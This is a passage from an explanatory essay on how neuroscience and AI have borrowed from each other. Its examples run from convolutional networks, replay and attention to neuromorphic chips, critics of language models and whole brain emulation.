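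Even both together did not always determine the answer. The 50 models fell into three groups in their predictions for T4c, a cell that responds most strongly to upward motion. The group that predicted this correctly had an average error of 5.297 on the task. Another group predicted that T4c responds most strongly to downward motion, and its error was 5.316, less than half a percent worse. The first group was also right about two cells that feed into T4c, which the second group got wrong. An experimenter who measured any one of the three cells could therefore discard the wrong group and correctly predict the other two. The best use of such a model seems to be to narrow the possibilities to a few and show which measurement would decide between them.

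Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works partly because real neurons connect to few others, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. They tested this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, treating one network as the "brain" and training another with the same wiring but unknown connection strengths. When each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, activity in corresponding neurons correlated at 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. Supplying even a noisy estimate of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. As with contravariance, constraints reduce the number of possible solutions, but here the constraints come from the animal rather than the difficulty of the task.

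The model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, and it does only one of the fly visual system's jobs. The researchers assembled its wiring from partial maps, assuming that the pattern repeats perfectly. They also chose one of the best-understood circuits in neuroscience so that they could check the answers, and therefore already knew which task to train the model on. Nobody knows the task that precisely for most of the brain. The stronger test will be whether the model's new predictions hold, including that a cell type called TmY3 belongs to a separate pathway for detecting motion.

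### Theory, tools and the sceptic's remaining ground

Only the dopamine work is clearly a case of AI's theory feeding back into neuroscience, and distributional reinforcement learning is the clearer example within it. Engineers developed it to get better scores from artificial agents, and it led neuroscientists to a pattern in their own data that they had seen and set aside. Connectome tracing and video tracking use AI's tools. The fly model falls in between. It uses backpropagation to fit unknown values, without implying that flies learn that way, but it also rests on the theoretical premise that a circuit's job helps determine its mechanism, which task-optimised networks made practical to apply.

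So engineering can feed back into neuroscience. But a more careful sceptic can accept all of these cases and still point out that neither the dopamine research nor the fly model shows that a network trained only to perform well will work like a brain. Game-playing agents did better when they learned distributions, which was a reason to look for the same algorithm in brains, but the evidence that mice use it came from recordings. The fly model matches individual cells because the researchers built the fly's wiring into it.

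The sceptic can also point out that the theoretical ideas AI has given neuroscience are few and short enough to write on one line. TD learning dates from the early 1980s, and distributional reinforcement learning changes one of its rules. Engineers understood both before neuroscientists tested them. Neuroscientists can't test a comparable rule from a large language model until somebody extracts one from its weights, which, as Zador notes, researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to do.

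It is also hard to say how much time the ideas saved. Neuroscientists had the recordings that Dabney and colleagues used, and might have explained the variation between cells a few years later without help from game-playing agents. There is much less doubt that AI saved time on the fly connectome, because nobody had another practical way to trace 140,000 neurons.

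## What neuroscience has given AI and whether AI still needs it

AI has also taken ideas from neuroscience, and it is just as hard to tell how much time they saved. Zador and colleagues, whose roadmap came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, write that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience". Their examples include the perceptron, convolutional networks and the attention mechanism in today's language models. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano gives a similar list in his Transmitter essay on the brain's "exclusive rights", but he thinks AI has been moving away from the brain for years.

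Lists like these mix mechanisms that engineers copied from findings about the brain with methods that already worked before somebody noticed that the brain does something similar. Dropout, for example, is a training method that silences randomly chosen units at each step, and Buonomano compares it to the way real synapses sometimes fail. But when Geoffrey Hinton's group explained the method in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction, in which a gene has to work with a random half of another parent's genes and so cannot rely on particular partners.

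### From a cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

Of the ideas in AI, convolutional networks have the strongest claim to being borrowed from neuroscience. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began moving bars and edges of light across a screen in front of cats while recording from single neurons in the visual cortex. Some neurons, called simple cells, responded to an edge of one orientation at one place. Others, called complex cells, also responded best to one orientation but kept responding when the edge shifted slightly. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel explained this by proposing that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that respond to the same orientation at neighbouring places, so it fires when any of them does.

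Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at Japan's public broadcaster, turned this proposal into a machine called the neocognitron, published in 1980. It alternates layers of S-cells, which detect a pattern in a small patch of the layer below, with layers of C-cells, which respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells responds. Each successive pair of layers detects larger patterns and tolerates larger shifts in their position. The names S and C refer to Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells.

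One essential feature did not come from the cats. Fukushima gave every S-cell in a group the same weights, so that all of them looked for the same pattern in different places. In a modern convolutional layer, the unit at position (i, j) computes

y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b) + bias)

where the sum runs over a small patch of the input x. The weights w depend on the position (a, b) within the patch, but not on where the patch is. If an image has 100 × 100 pixels and the next layer has 100 × 100 units, connecting everything to everything takes 100 million weights. Restricting each unit to a 5 × 5 patch cuts this to 250,000, and sharing the weights cuts it to 25. A brain has no known way to copy the strengths of synapses from one place to another, although neurons in different places may learn similar weights because they see similar things.

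The training method did not come from the cat experiments either. The neocognitron learned without labels, by strengthening the connections of whichever cells responded most. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues instead used backpropagation to train a network of similar design to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 64,660 connections, but many shared the same weight, so it had only 9,760 separate values to learn. It misread about 5% of new digits. In 2012, a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet, won the annual ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

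Neuroscience therefore supplied the local detectors, the pooling and the idea of stacking them. Engineers might have found these without it, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and learning to recognise it separately in each place is wasteful. Speech researchers were already sharing weights across time in the late 1980s, because a word likewise sounds much the same whenever somebody says it.

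In 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which lacks most of this borrowed structure. It cuts a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and has to learn how they relate to one another. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million photographs it did better. So an enormous supply of data could replace most of the structure engineers had borrowed from the cat's visual system. In 2012, however, nobody was training on that scale, and AlexNet's victory that year did much to persuade the field to invest in deep learning. The borrowed structure probably made that victory come sooner, even if later networks no longer need it.

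### Replay in the hippocampus and in an Atari agent

As a rat runs along a track, the place cells in its hippocampus fire one after another. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells that fired together on the track tended to fire together again while the rat slept. Later recordings showed whole sequences replaying much faster than they had occurred during the run. According to a 1995 theory called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores single episodes quickly and replays them to the neocortex, so that the neocortex can learn slowly from a mixture of old and new experiences without overwriting what it already knows.

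DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned dozens of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, also stores and replays its experiences. It learns from a version of the TD error, computed on Q(s, a), its estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s:

error = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the next situation, and "max" picks the best action available there. Successive moments of a game look almost identical, so a network that learns from them in order keeps adapting to the part of the game it is in and forgets the rest. DQN therefore stores its last million steps and trains on small random samples of them. The DeepMind team measured how much this helped by training versions without it.

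| Game | Score with replay | Score without replay |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 317 | 10 |
| *Enduro* | 1,006 | 142 |
| *River Raid* | 7,447 | 2,868 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894 | 1,003 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,089 | 373 |

In its 2015 *Nature* paper, the team called replay "biologically inspired". Two years later, Demis Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick used replay as a prominent example in a review where they urged AI researchers to keep learning from neuroscience. They compared DQN's memory to "a very primitive hippocampus".

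The dates don't fit this story very well. Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay for machines in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's report, for a practical reason: using an experience only once is wasteful when it is hard to obtain. The first DQN paper, from 2013, credits Lin. Neuroscience may still have had some influence, since David Marr had suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus passes memories on to the cortex. It may also have encouraged a company with several neuroscientists on its staff to take up a method that already existed.

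DQN's replay also differs from a rat's. It draws single steps at random, whereas the hippocampus often replays sequences in order, sometimes backwards. In 2016 DeepMind researchers solved the problem without the memory by running many copies of the game at once, so that the agent was always learning from different parts of it. This agent did better than DQN and trained faster.

AI methods then helped neuroscientists study replay. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw used reinforcement learning to calculate which memories an animal would gain most from replaying, given the choices it was about to face. The results matched several patterns in recordings of brain activity, including the tendency to replay sequences backwards after a reward.

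### Attention and the transformer

The transformer matters more to this argument than convolution or replay because it underlies nearly all of today's leading systems. Zador and colleagues count it among the ideas borrowed from neuroscience, saying that attention "draws on" the cortical principle of allocating processing to the relevant inputs. Buonomano replies that transformers don't do what most cognitive neuroscientists call attention, which is the brain selectively adjusting its processing according to what a person expects or wants. A transformer instead calculates how strongly every word in a text relates to every other.

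The history supports Buonomano. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who developed an early version of attention for machine translation in 2014, later recalled that the idea came from translation exercises at school, where his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. This was an everyday observation about how people translate, far from a finding about the cortex. His supervisor, Yoshua Bengio, suggested the word "attention" when the paper was nearly finished. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*, cites no neuroscience. Names like "attention" can mislead. Bavaresco (2026) argues against using terms from neuroscience and cognitive science to describe generative models in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, but accepts that some connections between the fields have been real and fruitful.

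Attention is also hard to build out of neurons. A transformer represents each word as a list of activities, x. From this it computes three further lists by ordinary weighted sums: a query q, which describes what the word is looking for, a key k, which describes what it offers to others, and a value v, which holds the information it will pass on. The relevance of word j to word i is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

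where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and word i then receives the average of all the values, weighted by its shares.

Suppose that in the sentence "Maria dropped the vase and it broke", the query for "it" is (2, 1) and the keys are (0, 1) for "Maria", (0, 0) for "dropped" and (1, 1) for "vase". If we ignore the other words, the dot products of the query with these keys are 1, 0 and 3. Dividing them by √2 and applying softmax gives shares of 18%, 9% and 73%, so "it" takes most of its new information from "vase".

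An ordinary layer multiplies activities by weights. A synapse can do this because its strength acts as the weight and stays roughly constant from moment to moment. In qᵢ · kⱼ, both factors are activities that change with every sentence, so no synapse can store either of them in advance. Buonomano calls this multiplication "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons". Some neurons can multiply two signals, including motion-detecting cells in the fly, but a transformer does it for every pair of words, and then multiplies activities again when it weights the values.

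Researchers have found a partial way around this. If the softmax is left out, the output for a word with query q is

Σ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = M q, where M = Σ vⱼ kⱼᵀ

Each entry in the table M is the sum, over all the earlier words, of one activity in v times one activity in k. A synapse that briefly strengthened whenever the cells on both sides of it were active would store one such entry. The query could then pass through these temporary synapses like any other input. Zador and colleagues mention such "fast weights" as a plausible neural mechanism for what a transformer does with its context. They are less precise than a transformer, which keeps every key and value separately, because M has a fixed size and words with similar keys blur together as the text gets longer. Brains might turn out to use fast weights to keep track of a conversation, but that discovery would have started from an engineer's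 invention.

Besides attention, transformers differ from brains in how they handle time. A decade ago, engineers working on speech and language expected recurrent networks, which were partly inspired by the brain, to be the best approach. These networks take in words one at a time and carry a changing internal state from each word to the next. They were hard to train because the error signal fades or explodes as backpropagation carries it back through many time steps. Engineers made progress by switching to transformers, a less brain-like design that avoids this problem by taking in the whole text at once and labelling each word with its position. Transformers therefore have no internal sense of time. Buonomano gives the example that ChatGPT cannot, without the help of another program, obey a request to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada.

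### Counting citations

Either side can pick individual histories that support its case. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports a citation analysis of the two literatures as a whole, by Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra. Duarte concludes that the connection between the fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Most of what neuroscience takes from AI is tools, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte adds that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience.

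Fontaine et al. (2024) used citations to study which disciplines shape the AI research done within neuroscience. They found that some STEM disciplines gradually became its main influence from the 1990s onwards. This is consistent with Duarte's picture of neuroscientists importing tools, but it doesn't show what AI researchers take from the brain.

The Transmitter published two commentaries in response to Duarte. One argues that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and that historians could also follow the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hassabis would be an obvious choice, since he wrote a doctoral thesis on memory and the hippocampus before he co-founded DeepMind. Such a history would pick up influence that was never cited, but it would have to show that a person's ideas, and not just their training, came from neuroscience.

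Citation counts can understate or overstate AI's debt to neuroscience, and nobody knows which error is larger. Thousands of engineers have used convolution without citing Hubel and Wiesel, which hides a real debt. The *Nature* paper on DQN, however, cites research on the hippocampus for a method that came from Lin, and a count would record that as a debt to neuroscience.

According to the other commentary, the number of brain-inspired AI papers is substantial and rising, but their share of all AI papers could still be shrinking. In an invented example, if 500 of 10,000 papers drew on neuroscience one year and 2,000 of 100,000 did some years later, the number would have quadrupled while the share fell from 5% to 2%. The number is a good measure of whether brain-inspired AI is an active field, but the share is a better measure of whether AI depends on it. The commentary also says that many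 design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain, but as dropout shows, a parallel can arise without borrowing.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against building human-like design into machines is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning. Sutton describes a pattern over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes theirs. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, dismaying researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed the same course.

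The vision transformer, which came a year later, fits the pattern well. But the lesson still allows some borrowing from neuroscience. Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space and objects, and wants researchers to build in general methods of searching and learning. A learning rule taken from the brain could be such a method. Sutton's own algorithm grew partly out of experiments on animal learning, and it has done better as computers have become faster. The Transmitter has published a call for neuroscientists to accept the bitter lesson too, which would mean relying more on large models trained on large amounts of neural data.

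Drawing on the history of computing, Buonomano expects AI to develop with almost no further help from neuroscience. John von Neumann's 49-page report of 1945, which set out the design of the modern computer, cited only one work, McCulloch and Pitts's paper on neurons as logic devices. Computers then developed almost independently of neuroscience, because the brain is only one way to process information. A digital computer can carry out many operations that are difficult for neurons, so engineers who restrict themselves to what a brain can do give up most of their options.

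Recent progress suggests that AI doesn't need new neuroscience to keep advancing. Zador and colleagues themselves say that frontier models are improving rapidly and solving open problems in mathematics, and this doesn't seem to have required any new discovery about the brain.

The workshop's answer is that mathematics and language are the wrong areas for judging whether AI still needs neuroscience. In 2023 Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors had already proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to deal with the physical world as well as a real one does. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. The 2026 report lists three weaknesses that its contributors think scaling alone is unlikely to fix: physical interaction, learning after training, and the use of energy and data. The case for borrowing from neuroscience depends on whether these weaknesses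 are real and whether neuroscience can fix them.

### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

Zador and colleagues write that AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes". One reason they give is that engineers usually design a robot's body and its control system separately, while brains and bodies evolved together. They propose co-designing the two so that the body does part of the controller's work. Tendons, for example, store energy when a foot lands and release it at the next step, so the nervous system has less to do.

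A walking robot built at Cornell University shows how much energy this can save. In 2005 Steven Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues compared robots by the energy each used to move a unit of its own weight a unit of distance. Their robot let its legs swing largely by themselves and used small motors only to push off. It scored about 0.2, much the same as a walking person, while they estimated about 3.2 for Honda's ASIMO, which controlled every joint at all times. However, the Cornell robot could do little except walk forward on a flat floor. The principle also owes more to the mechanics of legs than to research on neurons.

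The report's other proposal for robots draws more directly on the nervous system. When you turn your head, a reflex moves your eyes the opposite way within about 10 milliseconds, which is too fast for the cortex to be involved. If you put on new glasses, the reflex moves your eyes too far or not far enough, and the cerebellum spends hours or days correcting it. Zador and colleagues want robots to combine layers in the same way, with a bottom layer of fast, simple controllers that engineers can prove safe and a top layer of slower ones that learn. They don't measure how much this would improve on current designs.

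Robots controlled by ordinary deep learning have meanwhile become much better. The report itself mentions legged robots that cross natural terrain and a drone that races at champion level. The drone, from the University of Zurich, learned mainly by reinforcement learning in a simulator and won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions in experiments published in 2023. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots that put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and made beds in homes they had never been in. The robots used a network that was pretrained on images and text, then trained further on robot data that included recordings from about a hundred homes.

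These robots were slow and made mistakes, and the report is right that nobody can yet count on a machine to make an omelette in a strange kitchen. But the gap has been closing through more data and bigger networks, the methods that the report predicts will fall short. The best argument for neuroscience here is that experience with real objects is hard to gather. A company can copy text from the internet, but a robot has to pick up each cup in real time. The bitter lesson applies less easily where computing power is plentiful but data are scarce, although a good simulator uses computing power to produce data.

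### Learning after training

Most AI systems stop learning when their training ends. If engineers simply continue training a network on something new, it tends to forget what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zador and colleagues look for a solution in complementary learning systems, which combine a fast memory for single episodes with a slow one for general knowledge and use replay to carry information from the first to the second.

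Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias measured the benefit in 2019 on a simple task. A network learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, and at the end had to tell all ten apart. With ordinary training it got 20% right, because it remembered only the last pair. A method that protects the most important weights from change, modelled on how synapses stabilise after learning, also scored 20%. A third method trained a second network to generate imitations of the earlier digits and mixed them with the new ones. This form of replay, whose inventors cited the hippocampus as an inspiration, reached 91%. Training on all ten digits together gave 98%.

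That is a very large gain, and a clear example of one brain-inspired method succeeding where another failed. But the task is trivial by today's standards, and a company that has kept its old training data can mix them back in instead of using a second network to generate substitutes. Replay of this kind would be more useful for a device that has to keep learning but can't store everything. Other mechanisms are at an earlier stage. *NeuroAI Workshop 2027* (2026), a meeting planned for February in Montreal, aims to examine whether the way brains adjust their learning to context could reduce forgetting in large models.

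Current systems do have this gap, since their weights normally stay fixed while people use them. Engineers compensate by giving models longer contexts, search tools and files of notes. Zador and colleagues call these workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". That is accurate, but the workarounds may be good enough for many purposes. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's preferences or the layout of a company's software, but less well for skills, which people improve by practice and find hard to write down.

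The report overstates a related problem in claiming that when a language model invents a false answer, there is "no internal signal that anything is wrong". In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly. On suitably worded multiple-choice questions, the models' stated probabilities were also close to how often they were right. So a model often has at least some information about whether its answer is right but fails to use it. The way the model was trained is a more likely cause than a missing brain structure.

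### Energy and data

The report puts the electricity needed to train a frontier language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, and the human brain's power use at 20 watts. Over twenty years, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so the training run takes roughly 14,000 times as much. The difference in data is even larger. Children hear fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

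The energy comparison makes AI look less efficient than it is. Engineers train a model once and can copy it for any number of users, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Spread over 100 million users, 50 gigawatt-hours is half a kilowatt-hour each. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which Zador and colleagues themselves describe as countless training trials that gave the brain its starting structure. They suggest giving networks a similar head start by searching for compact rules that generate useful initial weights in place of random ones. A language model also learns a far wider range of facts than any one person does. Still, these points don't fully explain the data gap, since a child masters grammar from a tiny fraction of the language a model is trained on.

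The report's main proposal for saving energy is sparse, event-driven computing. In an ordinary computer, memory and processor are separate, and moving numbers between them takes far more energy than doing the arithmetic. In the brain, synapses both store information and help compute, and only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi copy this arrangement by placing each artificial neuron next to its own memory and keeping it idle until a spike arrives.

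The power savings can be large on suitable tasks. Chris Eliasmith's company, Applied Brain Research, ran a keyword-detection network on the first Loihi chip and reported in 2019 that it used 109 times less power than on a graphics processor (GPU), but only five times less than on a chip designed for small neural networks. The second comparison is a fairer measure of what the brain-like design contributed, because a GPU is built to process large batches and is badly suited to listening to one microphone. Keyword detectors are also very small, so we can't infer from this result whether the savings would carry over to a frontier language model.

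Mainstream engineers have been developing their own form of sparse computation. Many recent transformers use only some of their parameters at each step, although Zador and colleagues write that transformers use all their billions of parameters every time. A "mixture of experts" network contains many alternative blocks, and a small router selects a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or about 5.5%, at a time. This is much coarser than the sparsity of a brain, but it runs on the GPUs that companies already own. A neuromorphic chip has to outperform this combination, and it also needs new software.

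The argument for borrowing from the brain is nevertheless strongest on energy, because the brain does a great deal on 20 watts and engineers are far from matching that.

The report's long-term target, which it places ten to twenty years away, is a machine that matches today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, takes a similar view of the timing in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). He writes that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still reveal principles AI can use in the long term. In that time, though, engineers may find the same principles without neuroscience, as Lin did with replay.

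## Whether engineered AGI would be a detour

People who call engineered AGI a detour may mean a detour on the way to general intelligence, to a machine that works like a brain, or to an understanding of the brain. Several prominent AI researchers have said that large language models do not lead to general intelligence.

### Language models as an off-ramp

In February 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that large language models were an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul in October 2026, he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand, predict and act in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

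His reason is that language is unusually predictable. In a Chinese account of the visit, IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun says that next-word prediction suits programming and mathematics, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The comparison is uneven, because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move, but LeCun wants machines to acquire that same kind of background knowledge.

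AMI Labs is trying to provide it with "world models" based on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. In outline, one network turns what a camera sees into a list of features, z, and another predicts how those features will change if the machine takes action a:

predicted z(t+1) = P(z(t), a(t))

The machine can try out sequences of actions inside the model and choose the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. Because the model predicts features and not pixels, it can ignore details that can't be predicted, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects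 in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

François Chollet has made the detour claim most plainly. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention away from everything else. Later that year OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 76% of the puzzles in Chollet's original ARC test, which measures whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-4o, an earlier model, had solved about 5%. Chollet called o3's result a surprising and important advance, and in 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

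Richard Sutton, whose bitter lesson is often cited in favour of language models, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they were a dead end. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen if it acts, and that it has no goal in the world that it could use to check whether it was right. He expects systems that keep learning from their own experience to overtake language models.

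Jeff Hawkins, who founded the neuroscience company Numenta, starts from the anatomy of the brain instead. He thinks that each of the many thousands of columns of cells in the neocortex learns its own models of objects through movement, and that the columns then vote on what the animal is sensing. His Thousand Brains Project is building software on this principle. Its first system, Monty, recognises household objects by moving a sensor across their surfaces.

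Of these critics, only Hawkins wants engineers to follow the brain closely. LeCun's networks learn by backpropagation, Chollet wants to combine deep learning with a search over possible programs, and Sutton wants more reinforcement learning. If any of these three is right, language models are a detour, and the direct route to AGI is a different kind of engineering.

### What AI could do by late 2026

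Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the view that engineered AI is a dead end. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

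OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 mathematics problem about how sharply waves can focus. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, so the models were doing more than finding counterexamples.

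*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report of LeCun's visit, quotes him as saying that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. Even if language models cannot become general intelligence, they may speed up the search for whatever replaces them.

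Today's models have also moved towards what the critics asked for. Companies now train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so they learn partly from whether their attempts succeed. This is still some way from Sutton's ideal of a system that learns throughout its life.

The best models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 such questions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These results fit LeCun's diagnosis, as does the difficulty robots still have in unfamiliar kitchens.

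But these weaknesses don't show that engineering is a detour to general intelligence. That would require a shorter route through the brain, which nobody has yet demonstrated. No brain-inspired system yet comes close to language models across a comparable range of tasks. The comparison is not entirely fair, because such systems have received far less money, and Astera's billion-dollar programme may change that.

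### Copying the brain's learning without understanding the brain

The best argument that such a shortcut might exist comes from Steven Byrnes's essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. Many neuroscientists expect that understanding the brain will take centuries. Byrnes thinks they may be right, but denies that brain-inspired AGI has to wait until then.

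Byrnes gives the example of a small cluster of neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of a crustacean's stomach. Its cells interact in very complicated ways, but the circuit just produces a rhythm. An engineer who needs a rhythm can write sin(2πft), where f is the frequency and t the time, and ignore the cells. Byrnes argues that the same should hold for anything useful the brain does. There must be an understandable reason why it helps the animal, and a programmer who knows that reason can get the same benefit in another way.

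Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex. He thinks it runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, builds a predictive model of the world and uses the model to choose rewarding actions. Evolution cannot have prepared people separately for programming, chess and tax law, so people must rely mostly on general learning for such skills. The brainstem and hypothalamus contain instincts that evolution adjusted for many specific situations. Byrnes doubts that anyone will disentangle them all, but thinks AGI could do without most of them.

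Byrnes therefore concludes that the principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm. If a worm's neuron releases a molecule that slightly changes how the worm twitches, the change might help it avoid predators in a certain light, or it might be a by-product of getting rid of waste. Fully explaining the worm's nervous system would require settling millions of such questions. Explaining how people hold conversations and invent tools is a much better-defined task. He agrees, though, that any one behaviour of the worm would be easier to explain than human intelligence.

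Whittington and Dorrell give this some support by arguing that few biological details limit which procedures a brain can use. But they set aside how synapses learn, and the learning algorithm is what Byrnes wants to copy. Researchers also disagree about how uniform the neocortex is, since its areas differ in layers, cell densities and connections. Byrnes thinks researchers already vaguely understand the algorithm and could turn it into AGI within a few decades, though he calls this a gut feeling. He makes a good case that copying is easier than understanding, but gives much less reason to think that it is faster than ordinary engineering.

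Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, has a more organised plan for using the brain to design AGI. He argues that engineers could combine the known learning mechanisms in far too many ways to try them all. The brain already has general intelligence, so imitating its layout should narrow the search. In his "whole brain architecture" approach, some researchers draw a reference diagram of the brain's components and the information that flows between them, and others write software for each component. The diagram is needed because no engineer could master the anatomy of an entire brain.

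Researchers can't tell what a brain region computes from its anatomy alone. To fill in the diagram, Yamakawa proposes structure-constrained interface decomposition. Researchers choose a region and a function it seems to perform, break that function into smaller ones that could fit the known connections, and discard any version that conflicts with experimental findings. Researchers have begun applying the method to various regions.

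The result would be closer to a brain than a language model is, but only in how its parts are arranged. Two programs can follow the same diagram while their corresponding components use entirely different procedures. Even if Byrnes and Yamakawa both succeeded, most of neuroscience would remain undone, because they deliberately skip whatever an engineer doesn't need.

### Whole brain emulation

Leaving out parts of how the brain works defeats the purpose for someone who wants a machine that works like a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. Emulation is therefore strong equivalence with biological detail added. Max Schons, who led the project, says in the Allen Institute's *How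 far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are in a sense brain simulators.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the person's style and opinions very well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

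An emulation needs recordings of what neurons do, a map of how they connect, and a computer model that combines the two. Researchers have finished wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly, but they don't yet have all three components in complete form for any animal. The table draws on Schons (2025), a plain-language companion to the report, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, and on a later essay by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

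| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring map | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 50% | complete since 1986 | move a simulated body, often inaccurately |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 70–80%, about once a second | imaged, not fully checked | respond to visual motion by swimming |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 1% | complete | reproduce some feeding and grooming circuits |
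| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2% | small pieces | model about 52,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | close to 0% | small pieces | run every neuron in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

The worm *C. elegans* is the standard example of how hard it is to simulate a brain. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for four decades and still cannot reproduce its behaviour convincingly. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

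Part of the trouble with the worm is that it is hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width each second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. A small brain is therefore not always easy to record, and the failure with the worm is weaker evidence about larger animals than critics suppose. In the fruit fly, the problem is instead that neurons in the optic lobes are packed so densely that microscopes struggle to separate them.

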